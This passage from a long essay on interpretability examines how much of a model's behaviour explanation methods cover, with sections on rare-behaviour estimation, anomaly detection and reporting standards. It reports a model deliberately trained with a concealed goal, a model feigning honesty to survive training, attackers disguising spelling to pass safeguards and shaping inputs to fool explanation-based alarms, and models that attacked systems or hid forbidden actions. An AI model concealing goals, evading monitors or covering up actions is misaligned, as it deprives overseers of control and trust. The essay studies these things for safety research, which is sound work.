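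| The prompt is long | The team had not scaled the method past about 100 tokens, and longer prompts can give more complicated graphs |
| The model takes many internal steps | Tracing loses information at each step, and the errors compound |
| The prompt has obscure names or disguised wording | The dictionary lacks the right features, so error nodes dominate |
| The question is why the model didn't do something | The graph shows only active features |
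| The output copies an earlier word | The graph shows only a link from that word to the output |

Disguised wording can produce a tail input. The researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

But several of these situations are common. Names and technical terms recur in most texts, so models often have to copy them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads back to option B but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the answer. The main path in each graph is short and easy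 to read, but it leaves out the interesting part of the computation.

### Explaining attention, and testing more than one prompt

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to both prompts in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How much an attention head draws on an earlier token depends on a score, which is the dot product of a vector from the current position and one from the earlier position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and researchers can rank the pairs by how much they contribute. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs.

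On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, part of the score came from features marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the calculation in selected heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. On the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features directed attention to option B. So researchers could probably now understand more than a quarter of the original prompts. But Kamath and colleagues describe these examples as first attempts, and we can't tell from them how large the improvement would be.

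Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested one mechanism on 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly until the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, which cut its accuracy to 48.1 percent. They traced the errors to a refusal feature that reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing this feature raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to 120, or 93 percent. The result is preliminary, but unlike a study of one prompt, it shows how many inputs the explanation works for.

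Other researchers have used circuit tracing on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces why a model scored an incorrect token above the correct one. It is a better test of how widely such methods work because it uses models' failures on real benchmarks instead of prompts written for the purpose. The method was informative for some failures, but the paper concludes that it is "not universally applicable".

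Software can analyse far more attribution graphs than people can read. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of these graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. A correct prediction would be useful, but it wouldn't mean anyone understood how the model made the mistake.

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since put less emphasis on explaining models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. One of the newer tools is the J++ lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) uses to read out concepts from a model's intermediate layers.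 A tool like this might show that a model is representing "Texas" without tracing how that leads to "Austin".

### Circuits small enough to draw

Attribution graphs are hard to read partly because ordinary training produces tangled models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained less tangled models at OpenAI by setting most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

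The models were trained on Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. Each task is a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right token. They held everything outside the circuit at its average value. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

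The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make that mistake, and correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than finding a graph satisfying. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

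Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They measured the size of the circuits for the other 17 tasks, but that doesn't show that anyone has understood them. The string circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its components and the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter on text outside the task.

The main size measure is also barely affected by a few tasks that need far more connections than the rest. It is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the sizes. If 19 tasks needed 10 connections each and the last needed 10,000, the geometric mean would be about 14, while the ordinary mean would be about 510. The researchers also wrote the tasks to be simple and unambiguous, so neither mean would be evidence about the models' other predictions on Python code, let alone on other text.

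The approach may not extend to the most capable models either. Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and that it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun training sparse models to mirror existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

### What a case study can prove

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and limit their claims to specific examples. This is a good answer to the complaint that a quarter is a low success rate. One sound example is enough to refute the idea that language models never plan ahead. When Haiku wrote a couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. Suppressing them made it write a different line, ending in "habit". Failing to understand other poems wouldn't undermine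 this result.

But the example has to be sound, and the tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually alter whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement model predicts the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later but much less well many layers later. In one case, activating "unknown name" features should have made Haiku decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues say that such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

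Existence proofs also can't show how common a mechanism is, and the claims sometimes go further than the defence allows. The paper's introduction says that Haiku "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps. The evidence on planning is more mixed. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the features. Anthropic's public summary describes the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", while the paper calls the examples "undoubtedly a biased sample".

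The bias probably makes models look simpler than they are, because the method works best on prompts with short, simple mechanisms. Choosing such prompts is reasonable for discovering mechanisms, and it helped with a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. But it is a poor way to show that a mechanism is absent, and Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

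## Whether the hard-to-explain inputs matter most for safety

Explaining most predictions may be enough to learn how a model usually works. But a model that behaves well on nearly every input can still do serious damage on the rest, which suggests that the unexplained inputs deserve the most attention. The argument has four premises:

1. The most harmful behaviour is rare on the inputs that developers test.
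2. Rare behaviour tends to have larger or less faithful explanations.
3. Harm can go unnoticed where an explanation is missing.
4. Hostile users and automated searches make such inputs more common in use than in testing.

### Behaviour too rare for ordinary tests

A safety test usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that events nobody saw during development can become prominent once the public uses a model.

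In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate how often a chosen token would be a small transformer's top prediction on random text. They used eight kinds of text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in no particular order. To have correct answers to compare against, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no text that made the chosen token the top prediction.

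Importance sampling draws texts from a distribution in which the target is more common, then corrects for the change. If a text is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate even if none of the sampled texts produces the behaviour. One version splits the model's final activation on each text into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

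Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two. But it works only if the search finds texts that produce the behaviour, so it may fail on the behaviours that are hardest to trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching for rare events among a model's activations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied commercial models. They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. Write Q(n) for the level that only one query in n exceeds. They found that it often follows a simple pattern, where A and b are constants fitted to the ten highest values in a test:

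**−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−b)**

Suppose Q is 0.0001 for one query in 100 and 0.01 for one in 1,000. The logarithm of Q has halved with a tenfold increase in rarity, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is 0.1 for one query in 10,000 and about 0.32 for one in 100,000. A developer could therefore anticipate problems that did not appear in the test.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5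 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, an error that gives false reassurance.

Risk can also build up across many queries when each one is unlikely to get a harmful response. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful response. They also estimated the probability of a harmful response to each request with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, by steering each model towards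 harmful responses and then correcting for the steering.

Developers can also test a new model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last response from past conversations and having the new model write a replacement. Using about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour across several releases, and its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But the company says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

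Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get further into the tail by searching in stages, each starting from the worst prompts found so far. If a tenth of prompts produce a fairly long response, a tenth of those produce a longer one, and a tenth of those produce an extreme one, the extreme response has a probability of one in 1,000. They tested 12 models for runaway length and repetition. The probabilities depend heavily on how the method generates prompts, so the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

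These studies show that tests can miss rare behaviour, but not that the most harmful behaviour is always rare. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. The rate in GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000 responses, or about one in 2,800. The idea that the most harmful behaviour is rare is more plausible for the harm that remains after testing, because developers have a chance to fix what they see often.

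### Rare behaviour with a small explanation

The link between rarity and difficulty is the weakest part of the argument, though some earlier results support it. Kervadec and colleagues found larger traces for rarer words, dictionaries often lack features for rare concepts, and the published name circuit reproduced few of GPT-2's rare mistakes. But none of these studies measured harmful behaviour, and findings about rare words may not apply to rare actions. The name circuit also reproduced most of the mistakes once researchers added a limited set of attention heads, so those predictions were not inherently hard to explain.

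A rare trigger can have a large explanation, as AND does on its all-ones input, or a very small one if the trigger is a single special token. Many predictions with large explanations may be odd but harmless, such as the prediction of the word after "Then" in the sentence about the history of economics.

The results from Angell and colleagues raise a different problem, that a dangerous prediction may already count as explained. A request that gets a harmful response once in 10,000 tries may be an ordinary input. Such a small probability barely affects total variation distance, so an explanation can count towards coverage without accounting for the harmful response.

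### A hidden goal that was active in every dialogue

A harmful mechanism can also be active all the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. Those researchers trained it on documents about a fictional study, which claimed that reward models, which often score a language model's responses during training, have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It began to satisfy others too, including ones it had never practised.

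Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these supposed preferences. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, and it was active on all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were each active on 19 to 100 percent of the dialogues, but on at most 3 percent of the same texts without the format.

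The features also affected what the model wrote. One supposed preference was for poems that end with an extra verse about the task itself, and the model added such a verse about 85 percent of the time. Suppressing the features cut the probability of starting the verse from about 48 to 12 percent. In another test, the model listed some law schools and then, in 98 percent of samples, told the user to report crimes to the emergency services or to vote. Suppressing the features reduced this to 6 percent.

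In this model, explaining ordinary dialogues could reveal the goal. Suppose a method usefully explains a quarter of dialogues, and any useful explanation reveals the goal. The chance of missing the goal in 20 random dialogues is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. If the goal were active in only one dialogue in a million, the chance that it was active in none of the 20 would be 99.998 percent. Typical inputs can therefore matter more than hard ones, depending on where the mechanism is active.

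But Lindsey and colleagues note that most of an attribution graph is "boring", including features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. A researcher might still overlook a feature that is active in every dialogue because it could look like part of this background, and in this case the researchers already knew about the goal.

When the user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because of ordinary cooking features rather than the features for the hidden goal. Training had apparently created a separate habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes, so finding the general goal would not have fully explained this response. Since the researchers designed the model themselves, we can't use it to estimate how often real hidden goals would be active on ordinary inputs.

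### Treating a missing explanation as an alarm

A gap in an explanation need not go unnoticed. If a method measures its error on every input, developers can see where it fails and treat the failure as a warning. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops a related idea. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

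Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. On a trusted set of examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Researchers look for a mechanistic explanation of why the model predicts this, and call it the normal reason. When the model predicts from a new input that the diamond will appear, they test whether the normal reason still applies. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the cameras show the same picture, but the model should reach its prediction for a different reason.

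For a numerical version of the test, suppose a model's score for "the diamond will appear" averages 2 on the trusted examples, and a new input scores 10. The test flags the input if the mechanisms that normally make the score vary account for only 1 point of the 8-point difference, but not if they account for 7.5.

This is different from flagging every input that has a large explanation. A complicated input can have a large explanation that uses only the normal mechanisms, while a backdoor might need only one or two unusual parts. The Alignment Research Center similarly distinguishes unusual inputs from unusual processing, noting that either can occur without the other. Its approach could therefore catch rare harmful behaviour even if rare behaviour is no harder to explain than common behaviour.

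However, the trusted examples have to be trustworthy. In the hidden-goal model, features for the goal were active in every dialogue, so a detector that learned from those dialogues might treat those features as normal. The Alignment Research Center considers a harder version of this problem, in which a model answers honestly during training only because honesty helps it survive. The Center hopes that differences between answers on the training examples come from the model's beliefs, while later differences come from a change in strategy. A detector that explains these differences might catch the change even though the goal was always present.

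The method also needs a precise definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in large models. The Alignment Research Center had neither when it published the proposal, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), simpler detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. EleutherAI, a research group, had trained the models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The detectors had to detect this change from the models' internal activations, without examples labelled as abnormal. Even a reliable detector would show only that the model had processed an input unusually. Connecting such anomalies with bad behaviour is one of the core problems that Filan (2023) discusses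 in an interview with Mark Xu, who helped develop the approach.

### Two million alarms for a hundred dangers

Suppose a developer checks 100 million inputs, of which 2% resist explanation and one in a million is dangerous. If every input that resists explanation raises an alarm, there are 2 million alarms and 100 dangerous inputs. The table shows how the result changes with the share of dangerous inputs that are hard to explain.

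| Share of dangerous inputs that resist explanation | Dangerous inputs flagged | Dangerous inputs missed | Alarms per dangerous input found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 40,000 |
| 2% | 2 | 98 | 1,000,000 |

Even in the best case, 1,999,900 of the alarms are false. Investigating every alarm for an hour would take 1,000 people about a year. In the last row, dangerous inputs are no harder to explain than any others, and the alarm does no better than choosing inputs at random. For one alarm in ten to be genuine, at most one input in 100,000 could be hard to explain, even if that included every dangerous input.

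The alarm could still be useful as a first filter. Suppose a second, automatic test catches every dangerous input and wrongly flags one harmless input in 1,000. It would reduce the 2 million alarms to about 2,000 false ones and the 100 genuine ones. People could check those 2,100 cases, and the second test, which takes more computation, would have to run on only 2 percent of the inputs. This works only if the second test makes mistakes for different reasons than the alarm does. If it fails on the same strange but harmless inputs, many more false alarms will remain.

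A developer could also skip the investigation and have the model refuse whenever an explanation fails. How often it would refuse depends on whether an input is a whole request or a single token. If explanations fail for 2 percent of requests, the model would refuse one request in 50. If they fail for 2 percent of tokens, and the failures are independent, 99.8 percent of 300-token replies would contain at least one failure.

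The Alignment Research Center suggests shutting a model down after an alarm and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm. But it acknowledges that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or nobody may be able to judge what the model should have done.

### Inputs chosen by hostile users

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. For ordinary use over a few months, this may be close to true. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from before and after its release. With an otherwise perfect simulation, the change in conversations would have made forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest actual error was in the forecast for the calculator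 trick, which was 21 times too low, but they attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real tools.

Hostile users can change the distribution far more. Suppose a prompt would turn up by chance once in a billion queries. If someone posts it online and one query in a million is then a copy, it has become 1,000 times as common. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as their main example of rare inputs that people make common. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

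Automated searches for harmful prompts find failures that random tests miss, but they don't show how often those failures would occur in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter, or look for the wrong kind of attack and miss behaviour that matters.

Attackers want harmful outputs, though, and have no particular reason to seek inputs that are hard to explain. Sometimes the same trick produces both. Disguised spelling, a common way to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards, also left Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph full of error nodes. But once developers use missing explanations as an alarm, attackers have a reason to avoid inputs that lack them. The best attack would then be one that gets a small, accurate-looking explanation, for example by exploiting a feature with a misleading name. An alarm that works well in testing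 could therefore miss more attacks after release.

### What it is worth to find nothing

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding no problem in attribution graphs used for a safety case would probably be only "a very modest update" against the possibility of danger, because the method could easily have missed something.

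Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 25 percent of dangerous models, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 7.7 percent. If it detects 90 percent, the chance falls to 1.1 percent, and if it detects 99 percent, to 0.1 percent. These detection rates are invented, and they differ from coverage, which is the share of prompts the method explains. A method that explains a quarter of prompts might detect nearly every goal that is always active but almost no rare triggers.

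Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He suggested that developers who could look inside models might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks". Many people also argue that a clever deceptive model could fake good behaviour much more easily than it could fake its internal processes.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, used to accept this argument but now thinks it applies a double standard, because people who make it take the weaknesses of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has no comparable ones. Current tools leave errors, and finding evidence for a particular deceptive mechanism is much easier than proving that none exists. Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model to be sure. Nanda makes an exception for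 breakthroughs by future AI researchers, whose effects Nanda does not feel able to predict.

In the comments, one reader answered that 99.9 percent would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood, and any deception in the other 0.1 percent would have no effect. This is a good reply in principle, and it is why sufficiency tests matter for safety as well as for science. But the explained part would have to work well enough to replace the model. Another commenter pointed out that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the small pieces of a model that researchers have tried to explain.

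Another objection in the same thread is that parts that seem understood could carry hidden information, much as a "sports" concept can also carry information about gender. Many simple rules that each make sense could also combine in unexpected ways. A commenter on the other side argued that because companies train models so heavily to sound friendly, the models' internal activations may become a better guide than what they write. AI control researchers, who try to keep a model from causing harm even if it is deceptive, generally avoid relying on either the activations or the written output.

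The disagreement has narrowed since then, at least over what to do next. Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods and told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probes are a simple technique that works. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) argues for judging methods by their performance on measurable tasks related to safety. Neither probes nor such tasks require a complete explanation of a model.

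In December 2026, Lindsey said that one reason for the shift in Anthropic's priorities was that internal methods are becoming more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025, Nanda considered reading a model's written reasoning easier than interpretability. Written reasoning now looks less dependable, but internal methods are still incomplete.

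### What remains of the argument

Hard-to-explain inputs matter most when someone wants a guarantee. Suppose a developer claims that a model will never help with a certain kind of attack, and supports the claim with explanations that cover 98 percent of test inputs. Someone who can choose their own inputs may send only ones from the other 2 percent, and the explanations would cover none of them. The guarantee is therefore unsupported if the model might misbehave on an unexplained input that someone could find, even if rare behaviour is no harder to explain than common behaviour.

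The developer could have the model refuse every input whose explanation fails. The guarantee would then apply to every input the model answers, and users would lose help on the remaining 2 percent. But the explanations would also have to be accurate for the other 98 percent. An explanation could meet an error limit based on total variation distance and still miss a small chance of a harmful response, so the developer would need an error limit for that response specifically.

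For other purposes, typical inputs may matter more. A researcher looking for a hidden goal like the one Lindsey and colleagues studied would do better to understand a few dozen ordinary dialogues well than to pursue the strangest inputs. A developer trying to keep the average rate of a common failure low needs to know which inputs it usually occurs on.

After a serious incident, however, investigators can't choose an input that is easy to explain. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its effort on such investigations, including some into models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, so a method that explains 98 percent of predictions is of little help if the decision to attack is among the other 2 percent.

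## How to report what share of predictions is explained

A claim to explain 98 percent of predictions means little unless we know which predictions the researchers tested, how accurate the explanations had to be and how large they could get. Checklists already exist for related claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has one for methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. It includes a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that may affect the result. Barez and colleagues list "behavioural coverage" among the ways to measure how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. For coverage as defined here, researchers should report eight things:

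| What to report | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| The inputs, and how researchers sampled them | The result applies to ordinary use, when the inputs were simple prompts written for the test |
| The unit: token, prompt or task | A method that explains 98 percent of tokens also explains 98 percent of replies |
| The fidelity measure and error limit | The explanation reproduces the full output, when it only gets the top token right |
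| The size budget, and what counts as one part | A person could read the explanation |
| Coverage: the share of inputs that meet both limits | Nearly every input is close to the average |
| The median and high percentiles of size and error | The inputs that fail are near misses |
| The worst case found, and the effort spent looking | Nothing worse exists |
| How the researchers chose their examples | The examples are typical |

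Some figures from earlier sections lack several of these. The 84 percent for Steerling-8B is an average with no error limit, and Lindsey and colleagues give their estimate of a quarter without the number of prompts, so we can't turn either into a coverage figure.

The unit being counted matters even when a result is zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined test results from AI developers that were zero or close to it. OpenAI's figure counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts each. Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, so a zero means something different in each case. "0%" is even harder to interpret without the number of tests. No failures in 20 tests is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%, and 4 failures in 1,000 also round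 to 0%.

Dembinsky and colleagues warn that researchers who judge explanations from a few examples may pick favourable ones. Choosing examples at random avoids this. Researchers can also show the predictions at, say, the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of explanation size, so readers see what a hard case looks like.

### Plotting coverage

We can plot coverage with the size budget on the horizontal axis and a separate curve for each error limit. These are the points for the five invented inputs, A to E, in the first section:

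| Error limit | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts | 50 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The curves never fall from left to right, because any explanation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. A long flat stretch below 100 percent, such as the one between 20 and 50 parts with a limit of 0.10, indicates a tail. If every input needs the same number of parts, as with parity, the curve stays at zero and then jumps to 100 percent.

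The median explanation size is the size at which a curve crosses 50 percent, and the 95th percentile is the size at which it crosses 95 percent. A logarithmic scale for size helps when explanations range from a few parts to thousands. If a method gives every token the same number of features, there is only one size budget, so researchers can put the error limit on the horizontal axis instead.

Researchers should also say which search they used and how long they ran it, because a better search can raise coverage without any change to the model.

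### Systems that can decline to answer

Machine learning researchers already use the word "coverage" when evaluating systems that can decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of declining to a 1970 paper by Chow on when rejecting an input is better than risking an error. In selective prediction, a model gives each prediction a confidence score and withholds those that score below a threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of predictions the model doesn't withhold, and selective risk as the error rate among them. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

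Suppose a model's five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0 percent at 20 and 40 percent coverage, 33 percent at 60 percent coverage, 25 percent at 80 percent, and 40 percent at full coverage. The area under the curve is the average of these five risks, about 0.20. A lower area is better, but because it is an average, it doesn't show where along the curve the errors occur.

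We can measure an explanation's error directly, so we know that every explanation counted toward coverage is within the limit. A selective model, by contrast, has to use its confidence to decide which inputs to answer, because the correct answers aren't available.

That measurement doesn't show whether people have misread an explanation, but a risk-coverage curve could help. To make one, researchers could use each explanation to predict the result of an experiment on the model, rank the explanations by how confident they are in each, and plot the share of wrong predictions against the share of inputs covered.

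Reporting the average error only for the inputs a method explains is misleading, because a method can lower that average by explaining fewer inputs. Both kinds of curve help prevent this practice.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also uses abstention, but on parts of the model rather than on inputs. It addresses the problem that adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a search finds.

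The method starts with examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles. It deletes each example with a fixed probability (0.6 in the main image experiments), runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. After allowing for sampling error, it certifies a part as "in" if the part appears in more than 95 percent of the resulting circuits, and as "out" if it is missing from more than 95 percent. The method abstains on all other parts and leaves them out of the final circuit.

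To see what this guarantees, suppose someone changes r of the examples. If the deletion probability is p, there is a probability of pʳ that all the changed examples are deleted, in which case the search gives the same result as before. The share of circuits that include a part can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above a threshold τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. The largest r that satisfies this is:

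**r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down**

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. A deletion probability of 0.99 would raise r to 59, but the search would then need a large set of examples for enough to remain after deletion.

Anani and colleagues say the method guarantees that the decision on every certified part stays the same, but the formula ensures only that the part keeps its majority. For example, the search might always include a part unless one odd photograph is present. If someone swaps that photograph in, the part appears in only 60 percent of the circuits, which is still a majority, but the method abstains on it.

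The guarantee also doesn't cover fidelity. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits labelled 94 percent of images correctly, while the full model labelled only 7 percent correctly. The two therefore agreed on at most 13 percent of images. The circuits may have scored higher partly because the researchers ran each photograph through the circuit for its correct class, which could favour the right answer. The circuits recognise their concepts well, but they don't explain most of the model's predictions on these images.

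Abstaining made the circuits smaller. On the name task, certified circuits in GPT-2 reached full accuracy with 12.9 percent of the connections, while circuits from the ordinary search used 30 percent. Many of the parts discarded from an image model's circuit for digital watches responded to hands and wrists. Because the method reuses calculations, the 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search.

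### How many samples a high percentile needs

The 99th percentile of a sample can be lower than the true one by chance. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to choose a value from the sample that is probably at least as high as the true percentile.

Suppose we measure the error on n independent inputs and sort the results. Each error has a 99 percent chance of falling below the true 99th percentile. The k-th smallest error is high enough if fewer than k of the errors fall below the true percentile. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. For any percentile p, written as a fraction, this gives:

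**Pr(k-th smallest error ≥ true percentile) = Pr(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)**

To choose k, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a small margin to the percentile. With a margin of 0.005, k is 99.5 percent of n, rounded up. In a sample of 1,049 errors, that is the 1,044th smallest, or the sixth largest. On average, about 10.5 of the 1,049 errors lie above the true 99th percentile, and there is a 95 percent chance that at least six do.

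| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin | Samples needed | Error to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | Largest |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

The calculation assumes independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combine 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones to make a million pairs, so they count these as only 1,000 samples. That gives 93 percent confidence in their bound on the 99th percentile. Similarly, 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each don't provide 500,000 independent predictions, because tokens in the same text have a lot in common. Taking one token from each text avoids this dependence.

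### When a test finds no failures

If a method fails on a fraction f of inputs, the chance that it passes on n independent inputs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a perfect result 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

**f ≈ 3 / n**

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if 300 inputs produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million inputs. Medical researchers use the rule to bound the rate of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that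 seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

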